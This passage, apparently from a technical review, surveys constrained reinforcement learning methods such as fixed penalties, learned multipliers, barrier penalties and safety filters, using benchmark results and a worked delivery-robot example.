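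Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three for each setting. They then tested every agent in the same environment, without penalties or forced endings, for about 2,400 episodes per setting.

With no rule, agents in No Killing had a return of 37.05 and killed a creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing violations to near zero lowered the return to between 30.9 and 31.9 for every method, a loss of about 16%. At intermediate violation levels, all the methods also had the same trade-off between average return and average violations. The theory predicts this, because a linear penalty can already reach the best trade-offs between two averages.

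The methods differed in how they spread violations across episodes:

| Method in No Killing | Return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison with the multiplier method is the most informative, because the returns are almost equal. The per-episode agent exceeded one kill about a third as often as the multiplier agent, with no measurable loss of return. The absolute difference in frequency is small, perhaps because a second kill brings little benefit in this task. Allowing two or four kills instead of one didn't raise the return.

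Part of the fixed-weight agent's heavier tail (13.8%) reflects a different tradeoff between return and violations. A weight of 0.1 reduces the penalty from −10 to −1, while a kill adds about 2.5 to the return, so the agent gains by killing. It also earned slightly more than the other two agents. With the full −10 penalty and no early ending, agents committed at least one violation in about 1% of episodes, with a return of 31.8.

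The per-episode agent in the table, which is allowed one kill, also kills in about half of its episodes. The paper's tables disagree on the exact figure, giving 48% in one place and 56% in another. The plain penalty of −10 came close to eliminating kills, and the per-episode method with a budget of zero came closer, with a return of 30.9. A per-episode score has the clearest advantage when one violation is tolerable but a second is not.

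The gap was larger in Sustainability. At similar returns, 10% of the per-episode agent's episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% for the multiplier method. But this result is weaker evidence, because one repetition collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use the budget. Proportional Force barely tested the methods, because even unconstrained agents rarely broke the rule.

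Singh and colleagues also gave the extra input to agents with an ordinary linear penalty, to check whether it explained the result. These agents' tails stayed close to those of other linear agents, which suggests that the per-episode score was responsible. The study covers only one game, with three repetitions per setting, and doesn't include Sootla and colleagues' method or training with a CVaR constraint.

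### When the average is the right target

Singh and colleagues limit their argument to harms that good behavior in other episodes cannot undo. For a power or bandwidth budget, they recommend the simpler methods based on averages. If one delivery uses 30 watt-hours and the next uses 10, the electricity bill is the same as for two deliveries at 20, so capping each delivery at 20 would restrict the robot for no benefit.

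*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that minimises its average power use while keeping the average delay below a limit. It runs continuously, so there are no episodes to judge separately. The paper's algorithm also adds a running total to the state, but this total can fall as well as rise, so the transmitter can make up for a slow hour with a fast one. A budget on discounted cost does not guarantee that the long-run average stays within the same limit.

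The same quantity can need both kinds of limit. The delivery robot's energy use can average out over a month's electricity bill, but each delivery must also stay within the battery's charge. Using less energy yesterday won't help if the battery runs flat halfway through today's delivery.

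## Can training adjust the penalty by itself?

A designer who has chosen a budget for the average cost still has to find a penalty that meets it. The old method was to pick a weight, train an agent, check the result and try again. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how poorly a weight carries over from one task to another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque under 25%, so that the motors would last longer. The table below covers four of the robots, and each cell gives the torque followed by the reward.

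| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Weight adjusted in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 works well for the ant. With the same weight, the half-cheetah earns no reward, and the swimmer loses most of its reward but still exceeds the limit.

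Their algorithm, RCPO, adjusts the weight during training. It brought the swimmer under the limit while keeping most of its reward, but three of the six robots ended slightly over the 25% limit. The walker did better without any penalty, meeting the limit and earning over five times as much reward.

### The training loop

RCPO repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm records its rewards and costs.
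2. A neural network called the critic learns to predict future reward minus λ times future cost, where λ is the current multiplier.
3. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
4. The algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget, and raises λ if the cost is too high or lowers it if there is room to spare.

The critic learns fastest and λ changes most slowly, so that the policy has time to adjust to one penalty before the next. On the robots, the learning rate was 0.0003 for the policy and 0.0000005 for λ.

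The critic predicts discounted costs, but the torque limit applies to a plain average. RCPO therefore uses the discounted cost to update the policy and the actual average to set λ. In a small grid world with rocks to avoid, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version with no critic, which made all its estimates from complete runs.

### Why the penalty lags

The multiplier changes only after the algorithm has measured a cost, and the policy then needs time to react. With a budget of 1%, the right multiplier for the delivery robot is about 16.9. The multiplier follows the same rule as before, but each round the robot now moves only a quarter of its runs to whichever route scores higher.

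| Round | Penalty | Runs by the shortcut | Runs that hit somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 17.1 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 23.3 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 27.1 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 28.6 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 19 | 17.5 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 16.7 | 25% | 2.6% |

The penalty is already high enough in round 3, but the robot stays over budget until round 6, so the penalty keeps climbing during that time. It then falls slowly because the permitted route is only slightly under budget. The robot spends 14 rounds being more careful than the designer required, and then goes over budget again.

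One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated excess. Engineers do this with PID controllers, which also react to how fast the error is changing. If we add only the proportional term to the example, raising the penalty by 100 times the latest excess, the penalty peaks at 22.4 instead of 28.6, and the robot spends 3 rounds on the permitted route instead of 14. In experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, a multiplier with PID control exceeded the budget by less during training than a plain multiplier did on every easy-level task where either one exceeded it.

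### Penalising the excess

Other methods change the shape of the penalty. A hinge penalty is proportional to the excess over the budget. It is exact because a finite rate is enough. For the delivery robot, any rate above 16.9 works.

But the designer doesn't know that number in advance, and a very high rate magnifies errors in the estimated cost. P3O, a hinge method, can start with a low rate and raise it. In the version Tomilin and colleagues tested, the rate starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time while the agent is over budget. It takes 78 increases to reach 16.9, so a hinge can lag too. P3O learned quickly in their tests, but of the four methods whose training they analysed, it had the largest total excess on nearly every task.

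A quadratic penalty grows slowly just above the budget, which steadies training, but at any finite coefficient c the policy still exceeds the budget somewhat. For the delivery robot, the excess is 16.9/(2c).

Adding a multiplier fixes this. The remaining excess becomes

(16.9 − λ)/(2c)

so it reaches zero when λ reaches 16.9, with c still finite. With c at 1,000, a λ of 10 cuts the discounted excess from 0.0085 to 0.0035. The quadratic term acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. This combination is called an augmented Lagrangian, and according to Ramirez and colleagues it is equivalent to controlling the multiplier with the proportional and accumulated terms of a PID controller.

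*CSPO* (2026) builds on it by also measuring how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. The algorithm weakens the correction when a small change in the network's parameters would change the cost a lot, to avoid overshooting, and strengthens it when the cost hardly responds. A setting between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of the excess each correction is meant to remove.

The paper proves that the extra term leaves the problem's first-order solutions unchanged, because both the term and its slope are zero at the budget. These solutions are the policies at which no small change gives a first-order improvement without exceeding the budget. The paper also shows that a small enough update reduces the excess, but only when the excess is above a certain size. Below that size, the reward can still outweigh the pressure to reduce the excess.

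*CSPO* kept its average cost within the budget of 25 on all nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, each repeated five times. In PointGoal, where a simple robot visits goals among hazards, it earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for a standard multiplier method. An ordinary augmented Lagrangian earned 23.1, so the sensitivity scaling added little there. On the half-cheetah, *CSPO* earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also met the budget. *CSPO* used a correction setting of 0.85 for the walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so some hand-tuning remains.

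### Penalising closeness to the budget

A barrier penalty starts before the agent reaches its budget and grows steeply as the remaining room shrinks. The classic version uses a logarithm, which is undefined once the budget is exceeded, so training has to start from a policy that already complies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, avoid this by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line that continues past the budget. Their method, PCPO, has a constant τ. With room y left in the budget, the barrier pushes back with a strength of

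1/(τ × y)

up to a maximum of τ.

For the delivery robot, the barrier has to push back with a strength of 16.9. With τ at 20, it reaches that strength when 0.003 of the 0.0095 budget is left. The robot leaves that much unused and earns 7.08 instead of the best possible 7.13. The loss of 0.05 equals 1/τ, which is the most the barrier can cause per constraint, according to a theorem by Yang and colleagues. (Their full bound is larger because PCPO also gives the agent a bonus for exploring near the budget.) But with τ at 10, the barrier can never push harder than 10, so the optimal robot takes the shortcut every time. The designer still has to choose a constant large enough for the task.

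They tested PCPO on four simulated walkers and runners with speed limits, setting each budget at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. PCPO had the highest return of the five methods on all four, and its average cost was about 4% to 6% below the budget, as expected from a barrier. Its costs also varied much less. On the half-cheetah, with a budget of 450, PCPO's cost was 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for a multiplier method.

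One of their theoretical claims is that PCPO's total violation is always lower than that of multiplier methods, by a margin that grows without limit as training continues. This is too strong. If violations can't be negative, PCPO can't have a lower total than a multiplier method that starts within its budget and stays there, because that method's total is zero.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a bonus for staying under budget. The bonus levels off well inside the budget, so the agent doesn't abandon its task to collect more. It shrinks to zero at the budget and turns smoothly into a proportional penalty beyond it. The parameter η sets the rate of the penalty, and α limits the bonus.

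Hazra and colleagues claim that the resulting optimum is also optimal for the original constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the right multiplier. Their proof has a gap for costs just under the budget. When η is larger than the multiplier, the bonus there outweighs the reward the agent gives up, so the optimal policy's cost can fall below the budget by up to α × ln(η/multiplier). With η at 20 and α at 0.01, the delivery robot would leave about 18% of its budget unused, so its policy would be safer than required but not optimal for the original problem.

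The algorithm, IP3O, had the lowest violations overall in two of three benchmark suites and came close to the best in the third. α was 0.5 for speed limits, 1.0 for one set of navigation tasks and 0.1 for the other. At 0.1, the policy often broke its limit but got more reward. In a fourth test, with several cars sharing a road, IP3O got about as much reward as existing methods.

### What the benchmarks show

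Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not learn a separate multiplier. It computes each update by solving a small approximate problem that includes the constraint, which takes more computation. *CSPO* cites the 2019 study by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym as evidence that simpler methods can do as well as methods like CPO, or better. *CSPO*'s own 2026 runs are broadly consistent with that. On a task where a car has to press buttons, with a cost budget of 25, CPO's cost was 33.3 and the standard multiplier method's was 25.8.

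*CRAX* reports a broader comparison, in which Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on each of eight tasks at three difficulty levels, again with a cost budget of 25.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe, out of 24 | Highest safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | Fixed weight of 1 | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
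| P3O | Hinge penalty | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limited policy updates | 20 | 6 |

The sizes of the failures matter more than their number. PPOPID exceeded the budget five times, but its highest cost was 26.5. The fixed weight exceeded it twelve times, with costs from 34 to 418. On the easiest level, the same weight of 1 led to a cost of 151 when the agent had to push a block among hazards and a cost of 1 when a humanoid had to obey a speed limit. Nobody tuned that weight for each task, and a tuned one could do much better.

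An agent can also get a high safety score by doing nothing. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot has to walk with some feet raised, PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS all stayed far below the cost budget but earned a reward of 0.1 or less, while an unconstrained agent earned 15.6.

The reward rankings depend on settings unrelated to safety. PPO, which most of these methods build on, limits how far the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened this limit from 0.3 to 0.1, PPOLag's reward on the block-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. That put it ahead of FOCOPS, whose reward had been twice as high as PPOLag's before the change. The multiplier had been reliably keeping cost within budget, and the low reward came from PPO.

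They also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and the policies adapted each time. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, as one would expect if the trade-off curve gets steeper as the budget shrinks.

Small differences between methods deserve little weight. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval in *CRAX* still extended about 22% above and below the average score. On some tasks, three runs happened to give similar scores, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The *CSPO* results come from five runs and those of Yang and colleagues from six.

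### Constraints or fixed penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, engineers should stop using fixed weights and solve the constrained problem. They object to a fixed weight on the whole cost, but accept classical methods that penalise only the excess over the limit.

Much of their case is about tuning. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them worked. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Still, changing the weight changes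 the problem that training solves, whereas the step size only affects how well training solves it.

They also object that a fixed weight weakens accountability. If the requirement is "at most 1% of runs may hit somebody", relaxing it to 2% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 17 to 16 can have a much larger effect but looks like routine tuning. This is a good reason to write the limit down and measure against it, but a team can do that with a fixed penalty too.

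One objection to adjusting the penalty during training is that a fixed penalty is simpler, since it gives a single number to optimise and works with any standard training code. But a learned multiplier needs only a few extra operations per step, and it increased training time by 5.2% and 1.6% in two experiments. Finding a suitable fixed weight can take several full runs, so the multiplier often takes less computation overall.

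Another objection is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. One reply is that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting the requirement. That's true of the training objective but less convincing for the finished policy. If tests show that a policy meets the limit, the people the policy might hit have no reason to care whether the penalty weight was fixed during training.

The most serious objection is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' own examples, the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. No fixed penalty weight finds the answer, but plain multiplier updates don't converge on it either. The updates converge only with enough damping, which adds a setting to tune. They reply that this is a reason to improve constrained methods, since the penalised problem is just as irregular.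 A fixed penalty keeps the objective from changing during training, but training may still settle on the wrong policy.

When the budget is above zero, the evidence favours starting with an adjustable multiplier. A fixed penalty is still reasonable for mild preferences and for prohibitions with a budget of zero. For those prohibitions, any penalty above the threshold gives the right optimal policy, and methods such as the Minmax penalty can estimate a penalty size.

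### A robot trained without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, took the idea further by removing the reward altogether and defining the task only through limits. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from an arbitrary pose. By the end, every hip had to be within 0.001 radians of its target angle and every knee within a millimetre of its target position, with the body level. On the way, the robot was not allowed to fall, touch the floor with its body, or swing a leg faster than 2 radians per second. Each limit has its own multiplier, and training balances them.

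Ishihara and colleagues trained policies with five hand-designed rewards, and all of them failed to reach the upright pose in simulation, while the policy trained on constraints succeeded. Using this policy without further training, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried. As they acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show that rewards can't do this, since they didn't systematically search over the weights in each of the five reward formulas.

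With a multiplier, PPO failed to learn the task, but two other algorithms succeeded. The faster of the two estimates the whole distribution of future returns instead of just the average, which may help when the weights keep changing.

The multipliers changed as hoped. The one for keeping the body level rose while the robot was learning to do so, then decreased. The one for falling settled early because the robot soon stopped falling. But a multiplier decreases only when the measured cost is under budget, which can't happen for falling, floor contact or leg speed because their budgets are zero. In the tests, the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time.

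Ishihara and colleagues point out that the approach suits tasks with a definite end state. A task like "walk as fast as possible" still needs a reward because it has no natural limit to specify.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies its constraint. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is good. For example, a robot that never moves would satisfy a torque limit.

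It also requires the learning rates to shrink over time, with the multiplier's shrinking faster than the policy's, so that the policy eventually has enough time to adapt to each penalty. In the robot experiments, the multiplier's learning rate shrank by one billionth per update, so after a million updates it would still be at 99.9% of its starting value. The delivery robot example shows what can happen when the policy and the multiplier keep changing at comparable speeds.

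The hardest assumption to check is that the policy is within budget wherever small changes to it can no longer reduce the cost. Nobody can inspect every such point for a neural network with thousands of parameters. A walking robot, for example, might settle into a strained crouch where every small change to its policy raises the torque, although standing up straight would lower it. If the crouch is over the limit, raising the multiplier only holds the robot there more firmly. In the version of the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues run, the assumption has to hold for the discounted cost that guides the policy, and the resulting policy has to meet the real limit. They say that without these assumptions the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the constraint.

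The guarantee in *CSPO* is weaker and needs different conditions. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin, that the multiplier has a maximum, and that the reward and cost change smoothly with the network's parameters. The algorithm then approaches a policy that approximately satisfies the first-order conditions but need not be the best one. The bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the precision, so ten times the precision could take a million times as many steps. The practical version also clips its objective as PPO does, which creates kinks where the smoothness assumption fails.

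## What is guaranteed about a policy that was actually learned?

The threshold theorems describe the optimal policy, but training usually stops short of it. A policy can earn almost the best possible return and still break the rule occasionally. How often it can do so depends on how far the penalty exceeds the threshold.

### From nearly optimal to nearly safe

Let p* be the threshold penalty, P the penalty the designer uses, and V the highest return of any policy that never breaks the rule. The learned policy earns R before penalties and has a discounted risk of D. If P is above p* and the policy's penalised return is within ε of the best, then:

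1. R − p* × D ≤ V, because at the threshold no policy scores higher than the best one that obeys the rule.
2. R − P × D ≥ V − ε, because the best penalised return at P is also V.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (P − p*) × D ≤ ε, so D ≤ ε/(P − p*).

The delivery robot has a threshold of 1.67. If the penalty is 5 and the robot's return is within 0.1 of the best, its discounted risk is at most 0.03. The violation comes on move 2, so the robot enters the restricted cell in at most 3.2% of its runs. A robot that takes the shortcut at this maximum rate loses exactly 0.1 of return, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

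*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves a version for problems with a budget, where the penalty applies only to the amount over budget. If the penalty rate P is at least twice the optimal multiplier, a policy within ε of the best exceeds its budget by at most 2ε/P. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same result for agents that can't observe the full state.

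If ε is 0.5 and the penalty is 100 above the threshold, the discounted risk is at most 0.005. But at γ = 0.99, a violation on move 200 has a weight of only 0.135, so the bound allows a 3.7% chance of a violation on that move. It allows a 75% chance on move 500, and a 100% chance on any single move from about move 530 onward.

Raising P lowers the bound if ε stays fixed, but errors in value estimates tend to grow with the scale of the rewards. Suppose the threshold is 10 and these errors make ε equal to 1% of P. The bound on the discounted risk is then 2% at a penalty of 20 and 1.1% at a penalty of 110, and it stays above 1% however large the penalty is. If ε grows faster than P, raising P eventually makes the bound worse.

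It's also hard to know ε, because that requires knowing the best possible return. A designer who can run enough tests to estimate returns precisely would do better to count the violations in those tests.

Many convergence theorems bound only the average excess over all the policies that training passed through, not the excess of any single policy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object that policies under budget can cancel out policies over budget in such an average. The delivery robot that alternated between one round on the shortcut and ten on the permitted route would satisfy the bound, although it never had a policy that solved the problem.

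Wolf and colleagues instead penalise the square of each policy's own excess and prove a guarantee for the last policy. With suitable settings, its expected excess and its shortfall from the best result are both at most a chosen ε. Their agent aims to explore as widely as the constraint allows. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply to the two continuous robot tasks on which they also tested the method.

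### Practising on imagined violations

An ordinary agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it. The Q-learning robot needed three trips through the restricted cell before it changed its route. SMBPO, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, tries to move some of those trips into a learned model. The designer provides a function that recognises a violation from a description of the state, so the function works on imagined states as well as real ones. Training then repeats these steps:

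1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens. The first records come from random actions.
2. Several neural networks learn from the records to predict the next state and reward.
3. The algorithm sets the penalty C with the bound from Lemma 3.1, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
4. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the current policy for 10 moves, picking one of the networks at random for each move.
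5. It updates the value estimates and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined moves. Any violation, real or imagined, has a value of −C/(1 − γ).

A car that has only braked on an empty road could learn this way that it would hit a pedestrian 5 metres ahead. But the agent starts by acting at random in the real environment, so SMBPO doesn't rule out violations during training.

The theorem assumes that the agent judges each action by the worst of several predictions, and that one of those predictions is correct. The practical version averages the networks' predictions instead, because Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better and suspected that using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. Nothing ensures that any of the predictions is correct, because the networks all learn from the same records and can all be wrong about the same unfamiliar state.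 SMBPO also uses entropy regularisation, under which no finite penalty removes every violation.

The paper tests SMBPO on four simulated robots: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. Over five runs per method, SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four methods that learn without a model, including RCPO and another multiplier method, with far fewer violations. The paper plots the violation counts without listing them, so the exact reduction is hard to determine.

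Some of that advantage must come from the model alone, since an agent that practises in simulation needs fewer real moves to reach the same skill. MBPO is a fairer comparison because it has the same kind of model but no penalty. It learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more violations, which suggests the penalty itself helped. When C was fixed by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

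An appendix sketches an extension to random environments, where an action counts as safe if its risk of an eventual violation is below some limit p. The sketch doesn't work as written. Its formula for C requires q × γ^H to be larger than p, where q is the smallest chance that an action over the limit leads to a violation within H moves. But q can't exceed p, as also stated in the appendix, so the condition never holds. This is because an action just under the limit and one just over it have nearly the same expected penalty, so a slightly higher reward is enough to make the riskier one better.

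### Staying within budget from the first episode

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that multiplier methods are safe only in the limit and guarantee little about the policies used during training. Their alternative starts from a policy that already meets the budget. It gives every state an allowance for future cost, with the starting state's allowance no larger than the budget. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state, its immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state is no more than that state's allowance. By induction, the new policy's total expected cost is then within the budget. They prove that the acceptable policies include an optimal one if the starting policy is close enough to optimal.

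Later work also measures regret, the total return lost during training compared with using the best permitted policy from the start. If regret grows in proportion to √K over K episodes, then running 100 times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode to a tenth. Several earlier algorithms had a similar bound on total violation, which is less reassuring because 100 times as many episodes can still bring ten times as much violation.

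Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can, with high probability, keep every policy it uses within the budget while its regret grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm needs a policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the budget. It uses that policy until it has enough data to be confident about the policy's cost. It then overestimates every cost and reward by a margin that shrinks with more data, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget.

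The robot can explore because the safe policy's cost is below the budget. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to hit somebody in at most 1% of its runs and is known to be safe when it stays put. It can stay put in 99 of every 100 runs and try anything in the other, because it would remain within the limit even if that run were certain to end in a collision. If the budget is zero, the safe policy's cost can't be below it, so the theorem doesn't cover absolute prohibitions.

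"Zero violation" here means every policy's expected cost is within the budget. If the budget is a 1% chance of hitting somebody in each episode, the robot could train for 10,000 episodes, hit about 100 people and still count as having zero violation.

The algorithm may also need to use the safe policy for a very long time. For a gap m below 1, the bound on the number of episodes that use it is H⁴ × S³ × A / m², ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of moves per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 moves, 100 cells, 5 actions and a gap of 0.01, the bound is 8 × 10¹⁵ episodes. This is a worst-case bound and the real number could be far lower, but the bound is too large to be useful for planning a training run.

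A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts, if the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how far under budget it stays. The designer doesn't need to know which policy it is. The algorithm starts with a stricter budget than the real one and relaxes it over time. The total is a net figure, so episodes that stay under budget can offset earlier violations.

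Both algorithms keep separate estimates for every state, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of states for linear problems, where the designer knows d features of each state and action, and the rewards, safety scores and transition probabilities are all linear in those features.

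The algorithm works much like a penalty method that resets its weight before every episode. For each weight λ, it builds a policy that favours actions with a high combined score, which is an optimistic estimate of reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of safety. It then searches for the smallest λ whose policy passes the pessimistic safety test, halving the search interval at each step. If even the largest λ fails, it uses the known safe policy for that episode. An earlier algorithm for linear problems still allowed violations, and its computation grew exponentially with episode length.

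Kitamura and colleagues call this safety "episode-wise" because the policy used in each episode meets the limit in expectation. It is weaker than per-episode constraints that limit the cost of every run. The proof also requires the features to be known in advance. A neural network learns its features during training, so the proof doesn't carry over to the deep-learning methods used on most robots.

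### Penalising the filter's corrections

Shields and safety filters check each action before the agent takes it, and the designer can penalise the agent for triggering them instead of for having an accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a method called SAILR, in which a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that looks too risky compared with what the backup would do. The learning algorithm treats this as the end of the run, with a reward of −1, so the agent can learn from a near miss without having an accident.

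The SAILR paper proves that if the learned policy is within ε of the best in this modified task, its discounted risk is at most ε above the backup policy's, even after the designer removes the shield. This condition is demanding: with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, but guaranteeing at most one extra percentage point of discounted risk requires a policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard constrained methods, and its final policies could run safely without the shield.

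*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared penalties for violating constraints with penalties for being corrected by a safety filter. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds while staying inside limits 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would violate the limits. At each step, the filter used a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead. If the proposed action left no safe route, the filter replaced it with the closest action that left one.

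Some agents trained without the filter and received a penalty of β for every step outside the limits. Others trained with it and received a penalty of α times the square of the filter's correction. The second group also started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The maximum return was 250, and the returns below exclude the penalties.

| Training | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
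|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 didn't reduce violations during training. They appeared to increase, but with five runs per setting, that could be chance. Training didn't converge with β above 1. The filter almost eliminated violations, and the few that remained came from softening the limits so that the filter could always find an answer.

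A penalty on corrections can teach an agent to rely less on the filter, but it didn't make the filter unnecessary. Agents trained with a small penalty could barely fly without the filter because they had learned to depend on it. At α = 10, the return was the same with and without it. Even so, every agent broke the limits when tested without the filter, and none did with it.

The filter made each training step about five times slower in simulation. With the filter on during testing, the best return was only 2% higher than that of the best agent trained without it. The main benefit was fewer violations during training, which matters most when the agent trains on a real machine.

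The filter's guarantee also requires that the error between the real drone and its model stay within a set limit. In flights with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 but set the limit at 0.052, because they treated the largest errors as outliers. The proof therefore doesn't cover those flights, though the choice may be sensible engineering.

Each of these methods requires the designer to know something different:

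| Method | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A detector, and a penalty above the threshold |
| SMBPO | A test for violations that works on predicted states, and a simulation long enough to reveal an inevitable violation |
| Liu and colleagues, zero violation | A policy known to be strictly within budget, and few enough states to list |
| Kitamura and colleagues | A policy known to be strictly within budget, and features that make the problem linear |
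| Wagener and colleagues | The set of unsafe states, and a backup policy that is very likely to be safe from the start |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | An approximate model, a limit on its error, and a safe region with a controller that can keep the drone there |

A safe backup policy is easy to find for the delivery robot, because the robot can stop. It is harder to find for a drone, which has to keep flying, or for a doctor, who can't make a patient safe by doing nothing.

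### When conditions change

Suppose the delivery robot learns its route from coordinates, and after training somebody moves the restricted area onto the permitted route. The robot will drive through it on every run, because it learned to avoid certain coordinates and a penalty doesn't change its behaviour after training. To learn the rule the designer intended, the robot would need the area's boundary as input and training with many different boundaries.

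An agent that avoids danger well may also fail to learn how to recover from it. If it keeps well away from a cliff, it collects little data near the edge, so its value estimates there are unreliable. If a gust of wind then pushes it to the edge, its policy may not bring it back. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists poor exploration, changed dynamics and unfamiliar states among the obstacles to safe behaviour. Its method uses a generative model to produce states that fall inside a generous estimate of the agent's safe region but outside a strict one.

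Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in simulated diabetes care. An agent recommended insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient for each combination of age group and type of diabetes, then tested them on patients the agents had never treated. The agents couldn't observe traits that varied between patients, such as insulin sensitivity.

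| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier (PPO-Lag) | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |

On the training patient, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of time in range and a clinical risk index below 5. All seven missed both targets on the new patients. The eighth had already failed in training, with 37% of time in range. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a more varied group might well have narrowed the gap. Still, the result shows that meeting a constraint in training can be poor evidence that the policy will meet it for the next patient.

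Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the agents. The shield used a learned model, adapted to each patient's recent data, to predict glucose up to two hours ahead, and it discouraged actions predicted to take glucose out of range. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, this raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. For type 2 patients without a pump, the gain was only 4 points, and glucose levels became more variable.

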